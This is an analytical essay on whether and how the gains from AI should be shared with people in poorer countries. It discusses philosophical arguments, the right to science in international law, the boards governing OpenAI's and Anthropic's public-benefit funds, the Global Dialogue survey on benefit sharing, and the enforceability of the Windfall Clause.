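In *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics*, Andersson Lipcsey (2023) finds that most of the researchers reviewed expect rich countries to gain more from AI, partly because companies may move work back to their home countries. Some are more hopeful for poor countries, because small exporters there could benefit most from cheaper translation and paperwork. The review dates from five months after ChatGPT's launch, so it reflects theory more than experience.

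Later estimates from international bodies also suggest that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Cerutti and colleagues, estimated that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better infrastructure and skills would narrow the difference but probably not close it. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) warned that AI could reverse a long decline in inequality between countries, but also estimated that AI could add about two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific.

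Countries can diverge in this sense even as the poor ones get richer. Suppose AI adds 6% to the output of a rich country and 3% to that of a poor one. If income per person in the rich country was 50 times that in the poor one, it is now about 51.5 times. A Malawian farmer might reasonably care more about the 3% than about the ratio.

But these estimates predate the rapid progress of 2026, and they are mostly based on AI making existing workers more productive. If AI becomes able to do nearly all remote office work, low-wage countries will no longer attract much of it. The Philippines would be badly exposed, since its outsourcing revenue equals about 8% of its GDP. Malawi sells few such services and would lose much less directly, but it could no longer count on following the Philippines' route out of poverty.

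## Why would people outside the developers' countries be owed a share, or a say?

If an AI company paid a call-centre agent in Manila who had lost her job to its software, the payment could be a gift or something it owed her. The difference matters to her because the company would be free to stop paying whenever it liked only if the money were a gift.

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that developers owe something to everyone. Their central claim is that all people are entitled to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technology, meaning technology likely to transform many parts of life and create enormous value. They expect AI to qualify, but the claim might not apply if AI fell short of that. Both work at Google DeepMind but speak only for themselves.

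A material benefit is something a person can use. A free chatbot would count towards what a developer owes an English-speaking graduate in Lagos, but it would do nothing for a villager without a phone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not require a particular method, so markets, free tools, public services and cash could all satisfy the claim.

The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. Other doctors could have used the forceps to save mothers and babies who died in that time. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar design, and forceps became standard within a decade. The Chamberlens had stolen nothing, yet most people would say they did something wrong. The five arguments that follow are attempts to explain why.

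### Five arguments for a share

The argument from human rights holds that everyone has a right to the basics of a decent life, such as food, health care and schooling. If a technology is the only or best feasible way to secure one of these, people who lack the technology have a claim to it. In an epidemic, for example, patients' need for a drug can override its maker's right to exclusive control.

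Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI is not yet necessary in this way for most purposes. They say this could change if AI becomes more important and pervasive, and that the minimum people can reasonably demand may rise as technology improves. Another difficulty is that human rights duties fall first on governments. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that when a government can't meet its people's needs, the duty passes to whoever is most able to help. But the claim ends once everyone's basic needs are met, so it offers a lot to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty but little to a Filipino office worker who loses a good job but can still feed her family.

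Beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such limit. In its strictest form, it requires people always to do whatever produces the best overall result. Many philosophers reject this as too demanding, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use a weaker premise: people should do something extraordinarily good if they can do it with little sacrifice. Developers can do this by spreading AI's benefits widely.

The argument is weakest on cost, since Anthropic alone has roughly $900 billion in long-term spending commitments, which is hard to call little. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost is small relative to the potential gains. But almost any sacrifice looks small beside a benefit to billions of people, so this answer comes close to bringing back the demanding version. It seems better to separate the cost of building AI from the cost of sharing it. A developer has to build the model for its paying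 customers anyway, and letting one more farmer use it costs little. That supports cheap access more clearly than it supports giving away profits.

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country, and neither child chose where to be born. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also argue that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, so luckier people should help to correct this. They see technology as a powerful way to do so because it shapes a country's prospects for decades.

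This argument doesn't depend on who caused the inequality, so disputes about history can't refute it. But many people agree that the world is unfair and still deny that they have a duty to fix it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that defenders may "simply dig in and hold the line" here. The argument also doesn't single out AI companies, since a Swiss dentist has benefited from her birthplace too. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that rich countries are not making the transfers that would otherwise correct the inequality, which leaves more for developers to do. A developer might fairly ask why it should owe more because governments haven't done their share.

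The argument from shared knowledge is that those who draw on a common stock of knowledge should give something back. It does apply to AI companies in particular, because their models depend on centuries of logic and mathematics, on publicly funded science and on text that millions of people wrote. The American libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected to this kind of reasoning. He imagined neighbours who broadcast entertainment over loudspeakers, and argued that a person who merely enjoyed listening had no duty to take a turn running the system. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers do much more than listen, because they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it.

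That seems a good answer, but it raises the question of who contributed. A Kenyan who labelled training data plainly did, though a young child or a fisherman on a remote island probably did not. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can trace contributions so finely, so the practical solution is to include everyone. This may justify giving everyone something, but it doesn't justify equal shares. Developers could also try to meet their obligation by publishing their research or models. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that this would be enough, and some models may be too dangerous to publish.

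Their final argument concerns the injustice of global institutions. Hardly anyone can opt out of the rules of the world economy. Some protect industries in rich countries at poorer countries' expense, and others let whoever controls a government sell the country's minerals and keep the money. If such rules are unjust, the people who profit from them, or who have the power to offset the harm, should help to put things right. AI developers arguably profit from these rules and have that power.

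However, OpenAI did not write the rules of world trade, and the obvious remedy is for governments to change them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that the responsibility falls first on governments and the main beneficiaries, but think others share it when governments fail to act. The argument also relies on disputed economics. South Korea became rich under broadly the same global rules that critics blame for poverty elsewhere.

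A reader can reject several of these arguments and still accept the central claim. But the arguments justify giving different amounts to different people, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude only that developers owe everyone "something significant". Anthropic's fund was worth roughly $9 per person in November, and they don't say whether that would be enough.

### The right to science

One version of this claim is in international law. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed the clause because they saw access to science as necessary for economic development. Unlike the declaration, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) is a treaty, and its Article 15 recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress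 and its applications.

The Covenant places its duties on states. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020) is the most detailed guide to those duties, and is influential but not binding. Each state must use as much of its available resources as it can to work towards the right. A Malawian's claim is therefore first against Malawi, which has little to spend. The committee adds that rich states should support science in poorer ones and help make the results affordable there. They should also regulate multinational companies under their control, including when those companies act abroad, and provide remedies for people the companies harm.

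The United States signed the Covenant in 1977 but has not ratified it, according to CSIS's *Whither the United States on Economic, Social, and Cultural Rights?*. The treaty therefore does not bind the home country of OpenAI and Anthropic. American conservatives have opposed ratification, including Cowin (1993), who objected in *Human Rights Treaty Poses Dangers for America* that the Covenant embraced socialist principles and created rights to paid vacations, health care and "other expensive benefits". Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, ratified in 1976 and China in 2001, according to the Dutch government's treaty record, Verdragenbank's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*.

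Some lawyers think existing law already includes a duty to share AI's benefits. Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, argue that the Covenant makes closing the AI gap between countries a duty of international cooperation rather than charity. This is a reasonable reading for states that have ratified it, but the treaty does not specify how much Britain must spend, and it does not oblige companies to pay anyone.

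### Inventors, investors and citizens at home

Article 27 also protects inventors. Its second paragraph, reproduced in Utrecht University's *Article 27*, gives people a right to protection of the "moral and material interests" in their own scientific work. An engineer who spent ten years on a hard problem can reasonably expect to be well rewarded. Investors have a different kind of claim because they risked their money under laws that entitled them to a return. The UN committee distinguishes the creator's human right from most patents and copyrights, so someone who bought Anthropic shares would have to rely on ordinary property law.

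Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that a developer can owe everyone something and still owe some people more. They reject only an exclusive claim, under which the inventor may keep all the benefits. They also question how an inventor could acquire such a claim, because it would give everyone else on Earth a duty to leave the invention alone, and it is hard to see how one person could impose that duty on billions of people just by inventing something. A critic could answer that a farmer's ownership of her field raises the same problem, yet few people conclude that the whole world is entitled to part of her harvest.

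Hardly anyone argues that companies and their investors should keep all the gains, since they already pay taxes. The disagreement is over how large everyone else's share should be, which the reply doesn't settle.

An American senator might accept all of this and still put American workers first. Governments have special duties to the people who pay their taxes and obey their laws. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that full economic justice applies only among people who share a state. He thought we owe strangers abroad much less, though still some concern if they face starvation or early death from easily preventable disease. On this view, it would be fair for a public fund created by Congress to pay only Americans, at least as long as the world's poorest people got help in some other way.

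This objection is weaker against a company's own fund. OpenAI is not a government, it has customers in most countries, and it has promised to benefit all of humanity. A promise can create an obligation even if all five general arguments fail. A government can also put its citizens first and still share some benefits with everyone else.

A more practical worry is that large claims would slow invention. If investors expected to lose much of their profit, they would fund fewer risky projects, and a Malawian child might never get a vaccine that AI would have helped discover. Inventors may also already share more than they seem to. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2% of the value their innovations created, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices. But those gains go mainly to people who can afford the products.

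The UN committee says that patents encourage research but steer it away from diseases of the poor and can make medicines unaffordable. It suggests that governments reward successful developers of such medicines directly, so that their income doesn't depend on sales.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give Volvo as an example of generosity. After its engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, the company let other manufacturers use the patent for free. The design has saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Volvo could afford to share the patent because it sold cars, whereas a company that sells only AI could not give away its whole product. Taking a modest share of very high profits, as the Windfall Clause would, should discourage investment much less than giving the product away. It would still discourage some investment, because investors in risky companies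 count on a few enormous successes to pay for many failures.

### A share without a say

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh explicitly distinguish a right to benefit from AI from a right to help govern it. They think people probably do have a claim to a say over many advanced technologies, but they don't try to establish one in their paper. Citing it as proof that Kenyans do or don't deserve seats on OpenAI's board would therefore be a mistake.

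The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights interprets the right to science as including a right to take part in scientific progress "and in decisions concerning its direction". One reason is that the French, Spanish and Russian texts of Article 27, which are as official as the English, use words meaning "participate" where the English has "share". In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022), Prabhakaran, Mitchell, Gabriel and colleagues likewise apply the right both to people who do science and to those who benefit from it. But this is a claim on governments to open up science policy, and it doesn't give people a vote on what a private company builds.

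Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five arguments also differ in how strongly they support a say. Beneficence supports a say only if having one leads to better results. Someone who contributed knowledge could accept payment instead of a say, as a supplier does without expecting a vote on the company's board. The argument from unjust institutions supports a say most strongly, because part of the complaint is that people must live under rules they can't influence, which money alone does not change.

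Suppose a fund in San Francisco spends $1 billion a year in Malawi on medicines, clinic staff and AI assistants. That is about $45 per Malawian, and a fund the size of Anthropic's could cover it with a 4% annual payout. The trustees in this example all live in California and are honest and careful. Malawians still can't elect them, see how they reach decisions or appeal their decisions.

This fund has much in its favor. If it prevents children's deaths, their parents gain something far more valuable than a seat on a committee. Few people ask who governed the laboratory that developed their vaccine. Consultation takes time and money, and the people who take part may be local politicians seeking jobs for their relatives. The trustees could also give some of the money as cash, which would let each family decide how to use it without any collective body. If a fund with an elected council could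 deliver only $800 million, many Malawians might well prefer the $1 billion, though someone would have to ask them to find out.

Scholars in a movement called Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL) would be less impressed. According to Sriram and Anand (2025), in *The Ethical State and Subaltern Voices*, the movement's basic motives are resistance to the universalisation of international law and concern for the "have-nots". TWAILR's *TWAILing AI Governance* (2025) applies this to AI, describing international law as an instrument that sustains global hierarchies and the Global South as largely a consumer of AI rather than a producer. Malawi could receive money from a generous fund and still be largely a consumer.

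Effoduh and colleagues draw on TWAIL, among other theories of justice, for four tests of whether an arrangement is fair: who gets the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether the arrangement builds local capacity. They devised these tests for international cooperation on AI, but they also suit the imaginary fund. The fund does well on benefits and probably on costs, but fails on voice. How it does on capacity depends on whether it trains Malawians to build and repair the systems or only to use them.

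One objection to the fund is that it could come to dominate Malawi. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere at will, even if the power goes unused, so even a kind master dominates his slave. The trustees have no such power on the first day, when Malawi can refuse the money and be no worse off. Ten years later, the health ministry may have let its own supply system run down. The minister might then hesitate to fine the fund's parent company for misusing patients' data, even if no trustee has ever made a threat.

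The trustees could also misjudge what people need. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that the dominance of Western governments and companies often sidelines other countries' priorities. Paying customers can at least correct a company's mistake by refusing to buy, but people who receive a free service can't do this and have no vote. The UN committee cites the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield farming in the twentieth century, which helped to reduce famine but brought environmental damage and a risk of dependence on technology suppliers. The committee concludes that farmers should be able to choose the technologies that suit them and help to set research priorities. Surveys and honest trials could also catch many errors, but the trustees would still decide what to measure.

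The fund could also stop paying. This objection applies even if Malawians are owed only a share, because trustees who can cancel the money at will are not treating it as something they owe. A binding ten-year contract would solve much of this problem without giving Malawians any say over the projects, and a council of Malawians would be of little use if the trustees in California could still end the funding. The case for a say therefore rests mainly on domination and misjudged needs, and it grows stronger as people come to depend on the fund.

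It is less clear who in Malawi should have that say. Sriram and Anand note TWAIL's "uncertain relationship with sovereignty", since a strong state can defend its people against foreign powers but can also mistreat them. *New Global Governance Window* argues that exclusion from decisions about AI is itself a loss of freedom. It also cautions that there is no single Global South, and that speaking for whole regions can drown out vulnerable people within them. In Kenya, critics accused the government of siding with Meta against its citizens. If the fund gave Malawi's health minister a veto, the midwives might have no more influence than before.

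## Who decides what counts as a benefit?

Twenty-two people govern the two largest pools of AI company shares meant to benefit the public. Eleven sit on the OpenAI Foundation's board, seven on Anthropic's board, and four on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors. Within the law and their organisations' missions, they can decide whether to look for cures or give money to poor families, which country to start in, and what counts as success.

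The countries below are those of each person's main organisation, because official biographies give people's jobs but not where they live. The last row covers the commission that advised OpenAI on its charitable work in 2025.

| Body | Members | Country of work | Power over benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation board | Altman, Christiano, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, Nakasone, Ogunlesi, Seligman, Taylor, Vélez, Vince | United States, except Vélez (Brazil) | Sets the Foundation's programmes and appoints OpenAI's directors |
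| Anthropic board | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Hastings, Kreps, Liddell, Narasimhan, Razavi | United States, except Narasimhan (Switzerland) | Controls the Public Benefit Fund through the company |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Bernanke, Cuéllar, Fontaine, Shah | United States | Elects a majority of Anthropic's board |
| OpenAI Nonprofit Commission | Huerta, Lozano, Oliver, Ross, Zingale | United States | Made recommendations only |

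Only one of these 27 people, David Vélez, runs an organisation from the Global South. He is a Colombian who founded Nubank in Brazil, and the OpenAI Foundation says the bank now has more than 135 million customers. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) notes that another director, Adebayo Ogunlesi, was born in Lagos, though he made his career in international finance.

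Other directors have worked on health in poor countries. Sue Desmond-Hellmann ran the Gates Foundation for six years. Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis, worked early in his career on HIV, malaria and tuberculosis programmes in India, Africa and South America. That experience may matter more than a director's nationality when a board has to choose between work on malaria and work on Alzheimer's. But none of these people, including Ogunlesi, represents poorer countries, and patients there can't vote them off the board.

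### What the boards control

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's for-profit company and can replace any of them at any time, according to OpenAI. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors are also voting members of the company's board. The other two, AI safety researchers Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are non-voting observers.

This overlap probably makes it easier for the Foundation to get models and engineers from OpenAI. It also gives the directors a conflict of interest over what counts as a benefit. If they measure benefit by how many people use AI, a successful grant will often bring the company new customers, while a grant for mosquito nets wouldn't, even if it saved more lives. The directors don't always favour the company, though, since the People-First AI Fund lets nonprofits choose any AI product or none.

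The OpenAI Foundation has three priority programmes: curing diseases, AI resilience, and helping charities and communities use AI. Inside Philanthropy also lists an initial $250 million for "secure and abundant economic futures". Staff have considerable influence over which projects get the money. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the disease programme, previously directed more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, an American foundation. There he looked for neglected problems where a dollar could save or improve the most lives, such as strep A, an infection he says kills 600,000 people a year. That approach should favour poor countries, although the programme's first focus is Alzheimer's.

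The Foundation's choice of targets also affects what counts as a benefit. Its hepatitis C programme has a target for cure rates, but its farming programme counts the farmers it reaches. A farmer could presumably count as reached once she received a forecast, whether or not her harvest improved. Harvests are harder to measure than cures, but a trial in a few districts could measure them.

Anthropic's directors control the Public Benefit Fund more directly because the company owns it, and the announced terms don't give outsiders a vote on who receives money. Anthropic named AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem the fund might tackle, after it had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing them.

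The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust own no Anthropic shares, and the company has not said that they will help choose the fund's projects. They could still replace directors who spent the money badly. The trustees choose their own successors after consulting the company, but a large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls the arrangement an experiment.

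*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the website AI Lab Watch, argues that Anthropic has not shown that the trustees could do anything its stockholders opposed. The trustees have at least used their main power, which is to appoint directors, and their appointees became a majority of the board when Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment. Nobody knows whether the trustees would win a serious dispute with investors.

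Both companies draw their overseers from the same small circle. Christiano was one of Anthropic's first five trustees before he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The original group also included the heads of Evidence Action and the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which both run health programmes in poor countries. Only Neil Buddy Shah, from the Clinton organisation, remains. Anthropic says the current trustees have experience in global health, national security, law, policy and economics. That mix suits their main task of overseeing a powerful technology, but the company didn't recruit them to run an aid programme.

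### OpenAI's commission

OpenAI convened the commission in April 2025. Its leader, Daniel Zingale, had advised three California governors. The other members were the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, two leaders of Californian foundations, and Jack Oliver, a lawyer. Oliver had the clearest link to the Global South, as a former co-chair of the anti-poverty campaign ONE (Fortune's *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025)).

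The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission heard from more than 500 people over three months. It toured communities in California and took comments online, Newsday reported. The commission acknowledged that AI is a global force but said it had begun by listening "where our roots run deepest".

OpenAI didn't have to follow the advice. In a published statement, its board thanked the commission for "valuable input" but did not promise to adopt any particular recommendation. Yet several later grants resemble the commission's ideas. The commission suggested AI tools for tenants at risk of eviction, and the Foundation funded JustFix. It wanted money for community music and theatre, and the Nashville Jazz Workshop got a grant. According to the report, OpenAI staff were already working on hepatitis C care, so that idea may have come from inside the company.

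The Foundation seems to have been slower to accept proposals that would limit its discretion. The commission asked for public dashboards showing where grants go, regional groups of local institutions to help set priorities, and term limits for staff who award grants. The Foundation does not appear to have adopted any of these.

This consultation probably influenced what American communities received. If the commission had spent its three months in Lilongwe and Dhaka, the first $50 million might have gone to very different projects.

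### Who does the research?

Boards can draw on a small body of research about benefit sharing, most of it from Britain and the United States. Cullen O'Keefe and five co-authors published the Windfall Clause report in 2020 through the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The institute's largest donor was Coefficient Giving, then under a different name, which has also been a major funder of the Centre for the Governance of AI. The centre grew out of the institute and produced most of Dennis and colleagues' 2025 report. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who wrote the philosophical case for sharing, work for Google.

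The questions have changed since 2020, when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote mainly about the donor: whether directors could lawfully sign a promise to share benefits, how much a company should give at each level of profit, and how it might try to evade its commitment. They wrote much less about who should choose the recipients.

By 2025, Dennis and colleagues were also asking how sharing could help countries gain technological self-determination. Their team included Jake Okechukwu Effoduh, a Nigerian lawyer who teaches in Toronto, and Chinasa Okolo, who studies AI in developing countries and was then at the Brookings Institution in Washington. In a 2024 paper with Eze and Ufot, Effoduh had already used voice and local capacity as tests of fairness.

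The new authors are not the only possible reason for the new questions. From 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, which gave any researcher a reason to write about access to computing power. ChatGPT also made AI useful to people who would never receive a share of a company's profits.

The authors have changed, but little of the funding and few of the jobs have moved. An economist in Accra who wants to study whether Ghana should tax foreign AI services may still need a grant from a foundation in California, whose staff may be more interested in a different question. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, cites a 2020 count of 214 initiatives on AI ethics, governance and social good. Europe and North America, with about a sixth of the world's people, produced 58% of them. The count is old and includes much more than benefit sharing.

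Claire Melamed of the United Nations Foundation said in Devex's *Mind the AI gap* that the governments of over 100 countries are also excluded from forums where AI is discussed, such as the G7 and G20 summits.

### What have public consultations changed?

Both companies have asked members of the public to help decide how AI models should behave. In 2023, OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries and gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of doing this. OpenAI retained the power to decide whether to use the methods the teams designed. In 2025, it surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries and then revised some of the written rules for its models.

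In the same year as OpenAI's grants, Anthropic ran a project called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 American adults proposed principles for a model and voted on one another's suggestions. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the principles that had broad support. It showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's own principles and did about as well on tests of language and maths. Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the list for its commercial models.

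People in California or Ohio could claim some credit for this small but real change, but nobody in Kenya could, although Kenyans use the same models. Neither company's exercise covered how the company should spend its money.

### What did the Global Dialogue find?

One international survey did include questions about the money. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that organises public consultations on AI, ran it with the Windfall Trust, which works on ways to share AI's wealth. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports the answers of 1,041 people in 64 countries. Participants answered fixed questions, explained their views in writing and voted on other people's explanations.

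When respondents were asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services such as health care and schools, and only 10% chose cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash paid straight to people, and 9% chose government grants or better public services.

The organisers suspect that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. This fits other answers, in which 56% distrusted their government and 49% named corruption among their concerns about an AI wealth fund. The wording may also have mattered, because the first question was about a community's needs and the second was about a distant fund, which might seem better at sending money than running a school. A fund could justify almost opposite programmes depending on which result it quoted.

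Participants more consistently favoured the poor. If a fund had to choose which regions to serve first, 64% wanted it to start with the poorest, even if AI had not caused their poverty. With a limited budget, 55% would give more to fewer people in genuine need instead of spreading the money thinly. These answers suggest that participants would not want a fund mainly for workers who lose their jobs to AI, at least if those workers are American.

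52% of respondents preferred a small expert team when a fund was just starting, and 69% preferred a large representative council once it reached global scale. In choosing the council's members, 48% put expertise first, 34% preferred elections and 11% wanted governments to appoint them. These results give some support to the boards as they are today, but not to their keeping sole control as their funds grow.

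The sample averaged 16 people per country, far too few to tell what Kenyans or Indonesians as a group think. The organisers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants needed reliable internet access, most lived in cities, and 67% were under 35. 98% encountered AI at least weekly, whereas Microsoft estimates that 16% of working-age people in the Global South use generative AI. Using generative AI is a narrower measure than encountering AI, but the difference still suggests that the survey missed most of the people a fund for the poorest would serve.

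The organisers say that this was not a nationally representative poll. They were less careful in the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which summarises seven earlier rounds and describes the participants as "a representative sample of the globe". If those rounds recruited people in the same way, that description overstates how representative they were.

No AI company appears to have changed its plans because of the survey. Anthropic has not yet published its fund's rules, so it could still adopt the preference for starting in the poorest regions. A better survey would interview people offline in their own languages, and a company would say beforehand which decisions the answers could change.

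### One budget, four definitions

Suppose a fund has $100 million to help Malawi and must choose one measure of success. ChatGPT Go cost about $55 a year in India when it launched. The other figures here are invented.

| Meaning of benefit | What the fund buys | Result it could announce | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures found | Five research projects at $20 million each, each with a 10% chance of success | A 41% chance of at least one new treatment | The cost of later trials and delivery |
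| Users reached | A year of ChatGPT Go at $55 each | 1.8 million subscribers | Whether anyone learns or earns more |
| Income raised | $1,000 each for 85,000 families, after 15% in delivery costs | $85 million paid to poor families | Whether they are still better off years later |
| Local firms built | $250,000 each for 400 firms, half of which survive | 200 firms with 20 workers each | Jobs that would have existed anyway |

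The subscriptions would reach about five times as many people as the cash, assuming four or five people per family. But most Malawians are offline, so the fund might struggle to find 1.8 million who could use a subscription, and most of them would be in towns. The cash could go to the poorest villages. The firms would create only 4,000 jobs, but they might leave Malawi with engineers who could repair or replace a foreign company's software.

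The research may do nothing for Malawi, or it may do more than everything else combined. Five projects that each have a 10% chance of producing a treatment would produce half a treatment on average. If a successful treatment saved 10,000 children a year worldwide for 20 years, it would save 200,000 lives, so the fund could expect to save 100,000, at $1,000 each. If each project's chance were 1%, the fund could expect to save 10,000, at $10,000 each. Neither cost per life includes testing the treatment and getting it to patients.

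A villager would have no good way to tell whether the chance was 10% or 1%. A scientist who had spent years on similar treatments could make a much better guess, though scientists also tend to be optimistic about their own fields. But knowing the odds doesn't give scientists any special authority on how to weigh a child's life in 2045 against $1,000 for a hungry family now, or on how much to value having Malawian firms.

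Similar choices come up inside each project. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of an AI model that predicts tuberculosis. Its developers can tune it to miss fewer cases or to raise fewer false alarms, but improving one usually worsens the other. A false alarm may mean an anxious afternoon for a patient in Boston. A Malawian farmer might lose two days' work and a week's income travelling to a hospital, but if the model missed her case, she could infect her whole family. Developers who report only the model's overall accuracy have already chosen between these risks for her.

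### Should donors and experts decide?

The best argument for leaving these decisions to experts is that people rarely ask for things they don't know are possible. Few parents in Malawi would call a strep A vaccine a priority, because few have heard of the bacterium, though it can damage their children's hearts. A small team can also act quickly and take risks that a committee of local representatives might avoid. If the team wastes $20 million on a failed drug, other donors can try something else.

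Donors can also argue that the money is theirs and that they might give less without control over it. This argument is stronger for Anthropic's founders, who are giving away personal wealth, than for the OpenAI Foundation, whose directors manage assets that already belong to a charity. Local control has dangers too, and the survey participants' distrust of their governments suggests that many would not want a minister to replace the experts.

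Still, local people often know things that a distant developer doesn't. The Carnegie Endowment describes how Tanzania's government tried to use AI to decide which roads to repair. More than 95% of the country's roads are partially paved dirt, and existing tools, trained on smooth roads in the United States and Europe, didn't work well enough. The government worked with scientists to label images of Tanzanian roads and train a new model. This is an example of local officials fixing a technical problem, though, not of villagers choosing how to spend the budget.

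Controlled trials of participation have had mixed results. In *Power to the People* (2009), Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson studied 50 rural communities in Uganda. In half of them, residents received information about their clinic's performance and met its staff to agree on improvements. After a year, deaths among children under five were 33% lower than in the other communities. Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson later tested a similar programme at 376 Ugandan health centres. They found modest improvements in the quality of treatment but no measurable effect on child deaths. The later trial deserves more weight because it was much larger.

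Participation may increase people's satisfaction more than it changes which projects are chosen. Benjamin Olken (2010) randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose local projects through either the usual meetings or a direct vote. The two methods led to largely similar projects, but villagers who voted were much more satisfied with the results, a benefit that a donor counting only roads and wells would have missed.

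None of these trials involved AI or a fund worth billions of dollars. They suggest that consulting people is unlikely to make a good health programme much worse, but that donors should not expect consultation alone to save lives. The OpenAI Foundation could test this at modest cost in its farming programme by letting farmers in randomly chosen districts decide which forecasts and advice they get, then comparing their harvests with those in other districts.

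## Can a promise be credible when the people it is made to cannot enforce it?

A fund could ask every village in Malawi what it needs, choose its projects well and then stop paying. The villagers can rely on the money only if the promise is a credible commitment, meaning that whoever made it will still have a reason to keep it, or be forced to, when that becomes costly.

### Cheap to make, costly to keep

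Suppose an AI company promises to give away $100 billion if it ever earns $1 trillion in a year. If it has a 1% chance of doing so, the promise costs it $1 billion on average. In return it gets goodwill from customers, job applicants and regulators, worth perhaps $2 billion. The company gains from making the promise even if its directors don't care about the recipients.

If the company then earns $1 trillion, the payment costs the full $100 billion, and the company has already enjoyed much of the goodwill. Directors who care only about money will pay only if breaking the promise would cost the company more than that. The figures below are invented.

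| Cost of breaking the promise | Public statement only | Contract with an independent charity |
|---|---|---|
| Customers leave | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Staff leave or demand higher pay | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| Governments impose new taxes and rules | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| A court orders payment (80% chance) | $0 | $80 billion |
| Total | $50 billion | $130 billion |

The company breaks the promise in its public statement and ends up $50 billion better off, but it honors the contract. Real directors might also keep a promise because they believe in it, but they may have retired by the time the profits arrive.

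People in poor countries can do little to raise the cost to an AI company of breaking a promise. If breaking it would already cost the company $50 billion, losing every customer in the poorest countries, where it might earn $2 billion a year, would raise that cost only to $52 billion. People there also don't vote for the politicians who tax the company, and few of them work in its laboratories.

The company could also break only part of its promise. If $40 billion of the $100 billion was promised to people abroad, it might cancel that part, pay the American recipients in full and lose only $5 billion in goodwill. For similar reasons, governments have suffered little for missing aid and climate pledges.

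*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) describes how Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, tried to give away part of the huge profits it made from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits, and the Congolese, as colonial subjects, could not overrule him.

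### How the Windfall Clause would work

Under the Windfall Clause, a firm would commit early by signing a contract with a "distributor", an organisation that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. Each year's payment would depend on the firm's pre-tax profits as a share of world output. The rates rise in brackets, as income tax rates do, and become substantial once profits reach 1% of world output, the threshold O'Keefe and colleagues use for a windfall. Their schedule below is illustrative.

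| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this bracket that the firm gives | Payment if profits equal 2% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% of world output |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 0.2% of world output |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | Nothing |
| Total | | 0.209% of world output |

A firm whose profits equal 2% of world output would therefore give away about 10% of those profits. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so the firm would earn $2.4 trillion and give away about $251 billion. That is $31 a year for every person on Earth, or about $360 for each person in extreme poverty.

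The threshold is very high. In 2018, Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output, and O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company, Saudi Aramco, above 0.1%. The 20% rate would now begin at annual profits of $1.2 trillion, four fifths of Anthropic's total value at its IPO price. A firm that earned $1 trillion a year would owe less than $9 billion.

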